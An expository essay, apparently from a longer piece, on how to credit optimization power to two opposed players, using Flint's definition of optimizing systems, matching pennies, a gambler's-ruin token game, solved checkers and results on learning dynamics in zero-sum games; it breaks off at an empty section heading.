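# Two opposed optimizers in one game: how optimization power can be credited to each

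## Optimizing systems, zero-sum games and the problem of credit

In its broad sense, optimization means steering part of the world toward a narrow range of outcomes. A chess program does this by picking legal moves that make it more likely to win. When two chess programs play each other, each steers the same game toward a result that the other steers away from.

In the January to April 2026 season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a tournament for chess programs, the open-source program Stockfish met a newcomer, Reckless, in the final. Stockfish won 41 of the 100 games, drew 36 and lost 23, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* (2026). With draws worth half a point, the score was 59 to 41. Does the system made up of both programs and the board tend toward any particular outcome? And how much of the score is due to each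 program?

Organisers of computer chess matches have already had to deal with part of the credit problem. The best programs play so well that only lopsided openings separate them, according to the African Chess Confederation's report on the TCEC Season 23 final. Games therefore start from positions that favour one side, sometimes so strongly that whichever program has that side wins. A single win from such a position is hardly evidence that the winner is the stronger program. To correct for this, TCEC plays each of 50 openings twice, with the programs switching colours for the second game.

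That removes most of the opening's effect on the score, but not the opponent's. In the previous season an earlier Stockfish beat another program, Leela Chess Zero, with 36 wins, 43 draws and 21 losses, or 57.5 to 42.5. The slightly wider margin of 2026 may come from a better Stockfish, a weaker opponent or sharper openings, and nobody can tell which from the two scores alone.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, looks at chess from one player's side. He imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky cannot foresee either player's moves, and his guess at the best move would be the same for both. Yet he expects the game to end in one of the many positions that count as wins for Kasparov, because he knows Kasparov is trying to win and believes him powerful enough to do it. But he knows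 Mr. G's goal just as well, and from that goal alone he would predict the opposite. The prediction therefore depends on how powerful Kasparov is relative to Mr. G.

### The system as a whole

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) considers a physical system as a whole. He calls it an optimizing system if it tends to move into a small set of configurations from a much larger set of starting points, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. The small set is called the target set, and the larger set is called the basin.

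One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess x, say 1, and measures the error as (x² − 2)². It then shifts the guess slightly in whichever direction lowers the error, and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess partway through, the program continues from the new number and still arrives at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change. Flint counts every number that the machine can store as part of the basin, which is slightly too broad. With his published code, a guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of 30 leads to ever larger values. This doesn't undermine his idea, since he holds that every basin has an edge beyond which the system no longer recovers.

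The optimizing system in this example is the whole computer, including both the guess and the machinery. Flint distinguishes the "engine" of optimization, the part that does the work, from the "object", the part it works on, but he defines an optimizing system as both together, without a separate optimizer. The distinction is clear for a robot that moves a vase but does not apply to a tree, which grows toward full size and recovers from losing a branch without one part optimizing another. The researcher Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer of that person's income, since the income would stop without it. Flint replies that such questions in general have no answer, just as one cannot say whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

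Flint's definition is therefore suited to asking whether a chess match tends toward a particular set of states. We treat both players and what they act on as one closed loop, and look for a target set. But the definition doesn't help us divide credit between the players. Both programs are necessary for the match, just as a person's liver is necessary for them to earn an income, but we can't infer a part's share of the credit from the fact that it is necessary.

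In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from an agent's preferences and measures, in bits, how improbable a result at least as good would be without optimization. Flint requires neither an agent nor preferences, and tests whether the system gets back on course after a disturbance.

In a critical review of Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment, points out that his definition is essentially that of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time. Flint acknowledges the connection. She also finds the clause about disturbances redundant, because a system that is still inside its basin still has the tendency. In her view, the main shortcoming is that the definition leaves out learning, since an agent can steer toward its goal in a whole class of worlds without knowing beforehand which of them it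 is in. She also notes, as a less central difference, that a target set sorts configurations into hits and misses, whereas an agent's preferences usually come in degrees. This difference matters more for contests. Ignoring degrees loses little in chess, which has three possible results, but it would lose a good deal when two firms are fighting over a market and every percentage point counts.

### Opposed preferences

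Flint's definition does not cover opposition between the parts of a system, so we need game theory for that. The smallest useful example is matching pennies. Alice and Bob each show a coin at the same time, heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. A win scores 1 and a loss scores 0.

A strategy is a rule that fixes what a player does in every situation; in machine learning the usual word is policy. Matching pennies has only one situation, so a strategy here is just a probability of showing heads. If Alice shows heads with probability p and Bob with probability q, Alice wins with probability

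pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. Suppose Bob shows heads 60% of the time. Alice then does best to always show heads, which wins her 60% of the games. But if Alice always shows heads, Bob does best to always show tails, which wins him every game. Alice then does best to switch to tails, Bob to switch to heads, and the cycle repeats. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. The only one in this game is for both players to show heads half the time. With q at one half, the formula gives Alice one half whatever she does, so she can't gain by changing her strategy, and the same holds for Bob.

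Alice can also guarantee herself an average score of one half against any opponent by tossing a fair coin, and Bob can hold her to that score by tossing one himself. The payoff that each side can secure in this way is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has such a value, provided that the players may randomize. When Alice tosses a fair coin, she wins half her games on average however well Bob plays, so an observer learns nothing about Bob from her score.

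A zero-sum game is usually defined as one in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The scores above add up to 1 rather than 0, so it is customary to subtract one half from each. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, argues in *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* (2020) that the sum was meaningless even before this adjustment. The payoffs in game theory are utilities, numbers that express how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. Adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes none of the agent's choices. Each agent's scale is therefore arbitrary, and adding Alice's utility to Bob's is like adding a Celsius reading to a Fahrenheit one. Demski shows this by writing matching pennies in four ways. The last column, calculated from his payoffs, gives Alice's average payoff when both players toss fair coins.

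| Version | Coins match (Alice, Bob) | Coins differ (Alice, Bob) | Sum | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | always 1 | ½ |
| ½ less for both | ½, −½ | −½, ½ | always 0 | 0 |
| 1 less for Alice only | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | always 0 | −½ |
| Alice's payoffs times 100 | 100, 0 | 0, 1 | 100 or 1 | 50 |

All four versions are the same game, even though the utilities in the last one don't sum to a constant, and the equilibrium in each is the fair coin. The third version, in which Alice can only lose, seems unfair to her only if we read utilities as money changing hands.

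When the outcomes of a zero-sum game are plotted with Alice's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, they fall on a straight line that slopes downward, however the utilities are rescaled. In this sense, "zero-sum" means that the two players have completely opposed preferences. Demski prefers the term "completely adversarial", meaning that any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other. If players can randomize, only a straight downward line meets this condition. Elections do not meet it, even though they allocate a fixed number of seats, because both parties may dread the same result, such as one that ends in riots.

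Whether chess is zero-sum depends on how the players value a draw. If each values it exactly halfway between a loss and a win, the game is zero-sum. But suppose both players need a win to qualify for the next round, and each values a draw at 0.4 on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1. Both would then rather decide the winner by a coin toss than draw, so their interests partly agree. TCEC awards half a point for a draw, which makes the game zero-sum, at least if only points count.

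Demski's argument implies, though he does not say so, that we cannot assign credit by adding Alice's gain to Bob's loss and dividing the total, because the two have no common unit. A scheme for dividing the result must use a quantity that stays the same when the utility scales change, and the obvious candidate is the probability that Alice wins.

### The token game

That probability has an exact formula in the following game. A token stands on a track, five steps from each end. Player A has strength a and player B has strength b. At every move the token goes one step toward A's end with probability a/(a+b), and otherwise one step toward B's end. A player wins when the token reaches their end.

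Mathematicians know this as the gambler's ruin, after two gamblers who stake one coin at a time until one of them has all the coins. Number the positions from 0, B's end, to 10, A's end, so that the token starts at 5. Write p for a/(a+b) and q for b/(a+b), and let h(i) be A's chance of winning from position i. Then h(0) = 0 and h(10) = 1, and in between

h(i) = p·h(i+1) + q·h(i−1),

because the next move leads to one neighbour or the other. Since p and q add up to 1, the equation rearranges to

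h(i+1) − h(i) = r·[h(i) − h(i−1)], where r = q/p = b/a.

Each step toward A's end thus adds r times as much to A's chance as the step before it. The ten steps along the track together raise the chance from 0 to 1, and the first five raise it from 0 to h(5). So

h(5) = (1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴) / (1 + r + … + r⁹) = 1/(1 + r⁵).

B wins with the remaining probability, r⁵/(1 + r⁵). A's odds of winning are A's probability of winning divided by B's, or 1/r⁵ = (a/b)⁵.

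Pairing routes explains the fifth power more quickly. Every route by which A wins has a mirror image by which B wins. A's route, whatever its length, contains exactly five more steps toward A's end than toward B's, and its mirror image contains five more toward B's than toward A's. A's route is therefore (a/b)⁵ times as probable as its mirror image. Because this ratio is the same for every pair, A's total probability of winning is also (a/b)⁵ times B's.

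With a = 3 and b = 2, the token moves A's way 60% of the time. A's odds of winning are 243 to 32, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88.4%. The game lasts about 19 moves on average, long enough for A's modest advantage on each move to add up to a large advantage over the whole game.

An idle player has strength 1 rather than 0, because a player with strength 0 would lose every game to any opponent with positive strength, and if both players had strength 0, the rule for moving the token would divide zero by zero. When both players idle, the token wanders at random and each wins half the time. If B idles, A with strength 3 has 243 to 1 odds of winning, or a 99.6% chance. If A idles, B with strength 2 has 32 to 1 odds of winning, or a 97.0% chance.

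The token game is simple by design and proves nothing about real games. Its players make no choices, more strength helps against every opponent, and only the ratio of the two strengths matters. Each player has a single strength number, like a chess player's Elo rating, because the rules assign one. Even in matching pennies, no single number can describe a player's strength in this way, since always playing heads is the best reply to one opponent and the worst to another.

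## Whether a single contest has a target

There is a short argument that it has none:

1. An optimizing system moves into the same small set of configurations from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so despite disturbances.
2. In a contest, a change in the starting position, or in one player's strength, changes who wins.
3. So the system made up of both players and the game has no single target set.

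Computer chess partly supports the claim about starting positions, since in some TCEC openings whichever program gets the better side wins. A contest also resembles two systems that do not meet the definition in *The ground of optimization*. Balls rolling around a billiard table come to rest in a different arrangement if someone moves one of them, and a nudged satellite follows a new orbit with no tendency to return to the old one.

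Flint's definition is more permissive than the argument suggests. A target set may have many members, and a disturbance may change which of them the system reaches. For example, a tree that loses a branch grows into a different full-sized tree. An optimizing system also doesn't have to withstand every kind of disturbance. Flint imagines a robot whose goal is to get a ball to the bottom of a valley. Flipping one sign in its code makes it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls this property retargetability and uses it to describe optimizing systems, without concluding that the original system had no target.

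This weakens the part of the argument that concerns strength. Making a player stronger or weaker changes the machinery, just as flipping the sign does. The program that computes the square root of two has a target, even though editing one number in its code would make it compute the square root of three. Likewise, a match between A and B may have one target, and a match between A and a much-improved B may have a different one. The dependence on the starting position is a more serious objection, because the definition requires a wide basin.

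### Unequal players

When one player is clearly stronger, the joint system does seem to head somewhere, namely toward that player's wins. The token game shows how far this goes. By the same reasoning as for the start, with r = b/a, A's chance of winning from position i is

h(i) = (1 + r + … + rⁱ⁻¹) / (1 + r + … + r⁹) = (1 − rⁱ)/(1 − r¹⁰)

when the strengths differ, and i/10 when they are equal. The table gives A's chance from every position between the two ends.

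| Token's position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (start) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has 3, B has 2 | 34% | 57% | 72% | 82% | 88% | 93% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Equal strengths | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| A has 2, B has 3 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 12% | 18% | 28% | 43% | 66% |

With strengths 3 and 2, A still wins 34% of the time from one step short of defeat, and 57% from two steps, so A is more likely than not to win from most of the track. The basin for a ball in a valley has a sharp edge at the rim, but here A's chance of winning falls gradually with each step toward defeat. If "tends to" means "more often than not", the basin begins at position 2. If it means "nine times out of ten", the basin begins at position 6 and excludes the starting square. Flint names no threshold, though his own examples hardly need one.

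The no-target argument is strongest when the players are equal. Moving the token one step then changes A's chance of winning by ten percentage points, wherever the token stands. Nothing in the play tends to undo the change, because the next move is equally likely to go either way. The satellite likewise has no tendency to undo a change. The argument weakens steadily as the gap in strength widens. If A had strength 40 against B's 2, A would win 95% of games even from one step short of defeat.

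So the objection shows that at least one contest has a target, but that target is the stronger player's. B pushes the token toward the other end throughout, and someone who knew only the joint system's target would not know that B was pushing.

### Perfect players

Suppose instead that neither player ever makes a mistake. Their strengths no longer differ, and one might expect the game to end every time in its value, the result of perfect play by both sides. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) proved by computer in *Checkers Is Solved* that the value of checkers (draughts on an 8 × 8 board) is a draw.

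Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to examine one by one, so the team worked from both ends of the game. They began with every position that has a single piece on the board, which is a win for the side that owns the piece. From a position with two pieces, play leads either to a one-piece position, whose value they already had, or to a repetition, which is a draw. They continued up to ten pieces, building a database of 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forward from the opening position until they reached positions in the database.

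Schaeffer and colleagues put the forward search at roughly 10¹⁴ positions, a tiny fraction of the game's total. To prove a draw, the search had to show that Black, who moves first, can get at least a draw and cannot get more. One sound opening move is enough to show that Black can draw, and moving from square 9 to square 13 is such a move because no reply by White then wins. Showing that Black cannot force a win takes one adequate reply by White to each of Black's seven possible opening moves. The researchers call the game "weakly solved" because the result is a strategy that never loses from the opening position, with either colour, whereas a strong solution would give the value of every position that can arise.

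Two perfect players who start from the ordinary opening position will therefore always draw. But a draw is not the target of perfect checkers from every starting position. One line in the proof begins 12–16, 24–19, 9–13, and if two perfect players take over after these three moves, White always wins. Such starts matter in practice because tournament organisers consider the standard opening position boring and choose the first three moves at random.

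A value thus belongs to a position, and perfect play divides the positions of checkers into three basins, which lead to a win for Black, a win for White, and a draw. Within each basin the result is certain, unlike in the token game. But if someone removes a piece mid-game, the game may move to another basin, and the players will reach the new result just as reliably. Under perfect play, the result no longer depends on the players' strength, but it still depends on the starting position.

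It is also a little odd to call this convergence. The opening position is already worth a draw, and every perfect move keeps it that way, so the players preserve the value more than they bring it about. Flint does not count a capped bottle of water as an optimizing system for a similar reason. The water stays where it was, and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to get back in. A checkers player who blunders into a lost position doesn't get back to a draw either, at least against a perfect opponent.

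In some games, even perfect play doesn't determine how a single contest ends. In matching pennies, two perfect players toss fair coins, and on average half their games end in a match. If a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, the value of the game is one half, which is an average over many games and not a possible result of any single one.

### Every game ends

Perhaps the two players share a target, since every game in these examples ends. The token game ends when the token reaches either end of the track. This happens with probability 1 from any position and with any strengths, even if somebody moves the token during the game. Under Flint's definition, the two ends therefore seem to form a target set. The players may then reset the token for another game, but this doesn't matter, because Flint suggests that one could judge a system only up to some fixed time, given that every real system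 eventually runs out of power.

The target in the token game is small compared with the basin. The finished positions are only 2 of 11, and on a track of 1,001 positions they would be only 2 of 1,001. This distinguishes the game from the universe, which Flint excludes because its target is too large. The universe drifts toward maximum disorder, but nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder, so the target fills almost the whole basin. Flint allows that the universe might be an "extremely weak" optimizing system.

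Size is an unreliable test anyway. A commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that anyone can enlarge the basin by adding irrelevant variables. For example, adding a counter that has a thousand settings and returns to zero when the token game ends would make the target 2 of 11,000 configurations without changing the play.

A better reason to call this target trivial is that the game ends even if neither player tries to end it. Two idle players finish in 25 moves on average, instead of about 19. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki, discusses a more extreme version of this problem, in which any system can be said to optimize for whatever it ends up doing. The page doesn't treat this as a serious threat to the concept, but it says a good definition should deal with the problem and acknowledges that no formal definition is generally accepted yet. It also says that simple attractors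 can count as optimizers, though agents are the more interesting kind. On that view, the end of the game would still be a target, though an uninteresting one.

Unlike "the game ends", the outcome "A wins" depends on A. If an idle player replaces A against a B of strength 2, the chance that the token reaches A's end falls from 88.4% to 3.0%, while the chance that the game ends stays at 100%.

### The opponent as part of the environment

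Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, proposed reformulating Flint's idea using this kind of comparison. He defines a task as an environment together with a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target set. The object's performance depends on how quickly the system reaches the target and how well it withstands disturbances. Its generality depends on how many tasks it can solve and how varied they are.

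In a contest, each player's environment includes the other player. A's task consists of the track, an opponent B of strength 2, and the target of getting the token to A's end. Adding A makes that result likely, so A solves the task if 88% is good enough. B faces an opponent A of strength 3 on the same track, and its target is the opposite end. B wins 11.6% of games, 28 times as many as the 0.4% an idle player would win in its place. But the token still goes to A's end in most games, so B does not solve its task by Shah's definition. His measure of performance applies only to tasks that an object solves, so it does not apply to B.

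Flint replied to Shah that a robot that can put a vase anywhere must first receive the location, so strictly speaking a different object tackles each task. Similarly, the same chess code plays White or Black depending on a setting, and switching colour gives it the opposite target.

Shah's approach gives each player its own target, which Flint's view of the whole system could not do. But whether a player reaches its target also depends on the opponent, so "A solves the task" is a statement about both A and B. If B's strength rises from 2 to 4.5, A wins only 11.6% of games from the usual start, even though A has not changed.

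Shah had a related difficulty with software. An accounting program and its user together tend toward correct accounts, but he did not want to count the program as an optimizing AI. He suggested that the definition might require the system to keep its target even if the person behaves differently. In a contest, A would have to keep its target even if B behaves differently. This is a severe test because an opponent looks for the most damaging disturbance, while the disturbances in Flint's examples are mostly accidents, such as a lost branch or an overwritten number.

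The checkers program passes the test for a modest target, "a draw or a win", because from the opening position it gets at least a draw against any opponent. No better result can be guaranteed, since a perfect opponent would hold it to a draw. The proof does not have to include a way to punish an opponent's mistakes, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that it may not show how to win after one. Similarly, Alice's fair coin in matching pennies gets her no more than one half, even against the many Bobs she could have beaten.

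### A class of opponents

In a review of Flint's essay for LessWrong's *2020 Review*, Kosoy argues that agency requires this kind of breadth. An agent must cope with a whole class of worlds, which takes learning as well as optimization. If we leave learning out, she argues, a study of the risks from optimization must also cover runaway global warming and pandemics, since bacteria optimize for infection. These are different dangers with different remedies. Flint roughly agrees about breadth, since he told Shah that an object should be able to solve its task in a reasonably broad range of environments.

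A player's opponent is part of the world that the player has to steer, so one can read Kosoy's class of worlds as a class of opponents, although she was not writing about contests. The question is then which opponents A can beat, and A's result against a single opponent is not enough to answer it.

This works well in the token game. From the usual start, a player of strength 3 wins more than half the games against every opponent weaker than 3, and at least 90% against every opponent of strength 1.93 or less. A player of strength 4 beats all the same opponents and some others. The classes are nested, so the player with the larger class is better in a sense everyone can accept.

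In matching pennies, by contrast, always showing heads beats every Bob who favours heads, and always showing tails beats every Bob who favours tails. Neither set of Bobs contains the other, and we would have to decide how common each kind of Bob is before calling one set larger.

Alice can have both by learning. Suppose she knows nothing about Bob at first, and in each game shows whichever side he has shown more often so far. Against a Bob who shows heads 60% of the time, she soon wins about 60% of her games. She does equally well against a Bob who shows tails 60% of the time, where always showing heads would win her only 40%. This is a simple example of what Kosoy has in mind, since Alice doesn't need to know beforehand which Bob she will meet. It works only as long as Bob keeps to his habit, because a Bob who has worked out her rule can show the opposite side every time and win every game.

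## Whether two opponents who keep learning settle anywhere

Alice benefits from learning Bob's habits only while Bob keeps them. If Bob is learning too, every change by one player gives the other a reason to change. We can then ask whether the pair of strategies, rather than a token or a set of pieces, moves toward a target. A target set would be a small set of pairs that the players reach from many different starting pairs.

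### Two players who follow their gradients

In matching pennies, let x be Alice's probability of showing heads minus one half, and let y be the same for Bob. Alice's chance of winning is then ½ + 2xy, and Bob's is ½ − 2xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both players show heads half the time.

Suppose each player continuously shifts their own probability in whichever direction raises their own chance of winning, and does so faster the more there is to gain. The gain per unit of change is the derivative, which is 2y for Alice and −2x for Bob. So

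dx/dt = 2y and dy/dt = −2x.

The squared distance from the fair-coin equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x·(2y) + 2y·(−2x) = 0. The pair therefore circles it forever at the same distance.

If Alice starts at 80% heads and Bob at 50%, Bob begins to favour tails. By the time he is down to 20% heads, Alice has retreated to 50%, and she goes on to 20% while he climbs back to 50%. He then overshoots to 80%, she follows, and they return to where they began. Alice's chance of winning swings between 41% and 59% along the way and averages one half over each lap. (A start near a corner of the square of possible strategies would lead to a probability above 1 or below 0. If the players simply stop at those limits, the pair slides along the edge until it joins the largest circle that fits.)

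A nudge moves the pair to a slightly different circle, where it stays. The pair would remain at the equilibrium if it started there, but otherwise it never gets any closer, so the equilibrium is not a target by Flint's definition.

### Recurrence

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this behaviour extends beyond tiny games and naive learning rules to a broad family of rules known as "follow the regularized leader". A player using such a rule keeps a running total of what each option would have earned so far, then picks the mixture of options that maximizes the expected total minus a penalty. The penalty usually favours spreading the probability out. Without it, the player would always choose the option with the highest total.

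Different penalties give different rules. A penalty based on squared probabilities reproduces the circle above. One based on entropy gives multiplicative weights, a rule that makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its running total. In continuous time, this rule is the replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection.

The theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, meaning one in which both players use every option with positive probability. If both players learn in continuous time by rules from this family, even different ones, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The set of exceptional starting points has zero volume. Unlike the circle, a path in a larger game need not return exactly to its starting point.

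The proof tracks the differences between each player's running totals. How fast Alice's totals change depends on Bob's strategy, not her own, and vice versa. A cloud of starting points can therefore change shape as the players learn, but its volume stays the same. The proof also uses a quantity that never changes and keeps the differences within bounds. For multiplicative weights in matching pennies, this quantity amounts to the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q), where p and q are the players' probabilities of heads. Starting from Alice's 80% and Bob's 50%, the product is 0.04. It would have to fall to zero for either player to give up an option altogether, so neither does.

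Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that constant volume and bounded paths are enough for recurrence. If we record the cloud at regular intervals, each recorded cloud has the same volume and lies inside the same bounded region, which doesn't have room for infinitely many such clouds without overlap. So two of them overlap. If we run both back by the same amount of time, until the earlier one is the original cloud, the other is a later cloud that overlaps the original.

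These learners can't shrink a large set of running totals into a small one, which is a stronger obstacle to a target than anything in the previous section.

If the game has no interior equilibrium, part of the strategy settles. For example, if Bob can also forfeit and lose in matching pennies, his probability of forfeiting shrinks toward zero, but both players keep changing how often they choose each of the remaining options. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the players' strategies settle completely only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomizes in it. This would happen if the players of the token game could choose between strength 1 and strength 3. Each would do better with 3 whatever the other chose, so both would learn to choose 3 and keep choosing it.

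### Averages

Learners' average strategies do approach equilibrium, as is well known. Over a lap of the circle, Alice and Bob each show heads half the time on average.

The general explanation uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned per game, on average, by playing the best fixed strategy against the opponent's actual play. For the rules in the theorem, Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret after time t is at most a constant divided by t, whatever the opponent does. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) connects regret to equilibrium. Because Alice's and Bob's actual earnings always sum to the same constant, their combined regret depends only on what each could have earned against the other's average strategy. It equals what Alice could gain by switching from her average strategy to a best response to Bob's,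 plus what Bob could gain by doing the same. Game theorists call this total the duality gap. If both regrets shrink to zero, so does the gap, and neither player can improve on their average strategy against the other's, which makes the two averages an equilibrium.

The gap also shows that the average is a poor guide to current play. For a pair at (x, y) in matching pennies, the gap is |x| + |y|. On our circle, it stays between 0.30 and 0.42 for the strategies in use, even though it goes to zero for the averages. A newcomer playing against Alice could exploit her current strategy most of the time. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues point out in *The Harder Path* (2025) that if the strategy is a neural network, there may be no easy way to compute the average and play that instead.

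Even the average strategies can miss the equilibrium if the payoffs change over time. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studies contests whose payoffs vary in a repeating pattern, as in a seasonal market, while the equilibrium stays fixed. It finds that play is still recurrent. In one example, two gradient followers move around a circle, but the payoffs change sign on a fixed schedule, which amounts to swapping which player wants a match. The pair goes half a lap forward, a quarter of a lap back, and then three quarters forward to the start. They cross one quarter of the circle three times and the rest only once, so their average lies off centre, toward that quarter. Scaled to our circle, Alice would average about 44% heads and Bob 56%, however many periods they played.

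Fiez and colleagues prove that, for two players with finitely many options, average payoffs still approach the average value of the games in a period, so an observer who saw only the scores would notice nothing wrong.

In another example, the pair does come to rest, but only because the payoffs fade in proportion to 1/t². The players have less and less reason to move, so the pair turns through a limited angle and stops. Where it stops depends on where it started, so coming to rest doesn't by itself show that there is a target.

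### Learning in steps

Real learners update in steps, which can drive them away from equilibrium. If each player moves by the gradient times a step size s, x becomes x + 2sy and y becomes y − 2sx, and each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 4s². Each step leaves the circle along a tangent, so the pair spirals outward. James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras reported comparable behaviour in 2018. In *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues summarise this result and related ones as showing that many versions of gradient play and multiplicative weights diverge or cycle.

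A small change to the rule reverses the spiral. A player replaces the latest gradient with twice that gradient minus the one before, which is a guess at the next gradient. Researchers call such updates optimistic. Constantinos Daskalakis and co-authors proved in 2018 and 2019 that optimistic versions of gradient play and multiplicative weights have last-iterate convergence in zero-sum games, meaning that the strategies in use approach equilibrium, not just their averages.

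The table shows the players' distance from the fair coins in matching pennies. The step size is 0.05, and the players start from the same point as before, at distance 0.3.

| Who uses the optimistic update | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 0.49 | at least 0.5 |
| Alice only | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Both players | 0.18 | 0.002 |

With plain steps, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step. When both players extrapolate, they add an inward pull of about 1% per step, so the distance shrinks by about 0.5% instead. When only Alice extrapolates, the pull is half as strong and almost exactly cancels the growth, so the pair stays close to its original circle. Whether the pair settles therefore depends on both learning rules, and Alice cannot make it settle alone with this update.

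Another remedy is regularization, which here means adding a penalty to the game itself that pulls each player toward a reference strategy. The penalties in the recurrence theorem are also regularization, but they only affect how a player responds to past payoffs. With a pull of strength c toward the fair coin, the equations become dx/dt = 2y − cx and dy/dt = −2x − cy, and the distance from the fair coins shrinks exponentially. In practice nobody knows the equilibrium beforehand, so the reference will be somewhere else, and the players settle closer to the equilibrium than the reference is, but not at it. With c = ½ and a reference at distance 0.2 from the fair coins, they settle at distance 0.049. If they take that point as the next reference and repeat, they settle at 0.012, and each further round cuts the distance to about a quarter. Julien Perolat and colleagues developed a method of this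 kind, which DeepMind used in 2022 for a program that learned Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, by playing against itself.

### Common and rotating parts

David Balduzzi and colleagues gave a general account of when players circle in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018). They use a matrix that records how each player's gradient changes with each player's strategy. For matching pennies the gradients are 2y and −2x, so the matrix has rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0). Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which stays the same when we swap rows and columns, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign.

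Most games have both a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. If only the symmetric part is present, all the players are in effect climbing the same hill (or descending it, if we count losses instead of payoffs). This would happen if Bob also wanted the coins to match. His gradient would be 2x, the matrix would have rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), and both players would climb the function 2xy until they always showed the same side. If only the antisymmetric part is present, the players keep moving as they follow their gradients, but some quantity stays constant, as their distance from the equilibrium does in matching pennies.

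The remedies in the previous section work by adding a common part to a game that has none. The pull toward a reference adds −c to each diagonal entry of the matrix, and this addition is symmetric. In matching pennies, it gives both players a shared slope down to the middle. The optimistic update has a similar effect because a rotating gradient changes direction as the pair moves, and extrapolating that change points inward.

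The symmetric and antisymmetric parts don't reliably measure how far the players agree and how far they oppose each other, because the split depends on their arbitrary utility scales. If we multiply Alice's payoffs by 100, as in Demski's table, the game stays the same but the matrix has rows (0, 200) and (−2, 0). Its symmetric part has entries of 99 and its antisymmetric part has entries of 101 and −101, as if the players' interests were nearly half shared. The path changes from a circle to an ellipse ten times as wide in Alice's direction as in Bob's. It still goes round forever, which is consistent with Mertikopoulos and colleagues' finding that recurrence survives any such rescaling.

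### How fast the strategies in use converge

Recently, researchers have mostly studied how quickly players can reach equilibrium and what they need to observe along the way. Play that converges in principle can still do so very slowly. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that optimistic multiplicative weights can take arbitrarily long to converge in some games, even when players have only a few options.

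Their own solution is for each player to run an ordinary learning rule privately and play the running average of the strategies it recommends. To update the rule, the player needs to know how it would have done against the opponent's latest private recommendation, which was never played. The player can work this out because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy. If Bob's average was 50% heads after nine rounds and 52% after ten, his tenth recommendation must have been 70% heads, since 10 × 52 − 9 × 50 = 70. The duality gap of the strategies in use shrinks in proportion to log(d)/T, where T is the number of rounds and d is the number of options.

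That calculation assumes that players learn how every option would have done. Fiegel and colleagues prove that when players see only their own payoffs, the gap for the strategies in use can shrink no faster than T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, if the bound is to hold with high probability. The gap for the averages can shrink at a rate of T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take 10,000 rounds for the averages and 100 million for the strategies in use.

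The reason is specific to contests. Fiegel and colleagues use a version of matching pennies whose payoffs contain a small unknown amount, which Alice must learn to find her equilibrium strategy. When Bob plays his own equilibrium strategy, both of her options earn the same on average, whatever the unknown amount is, so she learns nothing about it from her results. The closer Bob gets to equilibrium, the less she can learn.

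Players who can see each other's moves avoid this difficulty. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that makes the strategies in use converge at the faster rate, T to the power −½. Many contests meet this condition. Firms, for example, can usually see their competitors' prices.

Fasoulakis and colleagues study a rule for players who know how well each option would do. Each player imagines taking a large step toward a best response, then takes a small real step based on where the opponent would be after the imagined step. They prove that the gap shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, although the factor depends on the game. Close to equilibrium, their proof requires that the equilibrium be unique. They also show that the rule does not guarantee low regret. Two players who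 both use it will reach equilibrium, but a player who uses it against any other opponent is not generally guaranteed to do well.

With rules like these, the pair of players does form an optimizing system. In matching pennies with two optimistic learners, the target is for each player to choose heads with probability one half, and the players return to it after a small disturbance. Each player is trying to win, not to reach this target, and at the target each wins half the time. In other games the equilibrium may favour one side, but the payoffs determine by how much, regardless of how quickly either player learns.

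### A player who knows the other's learning rule

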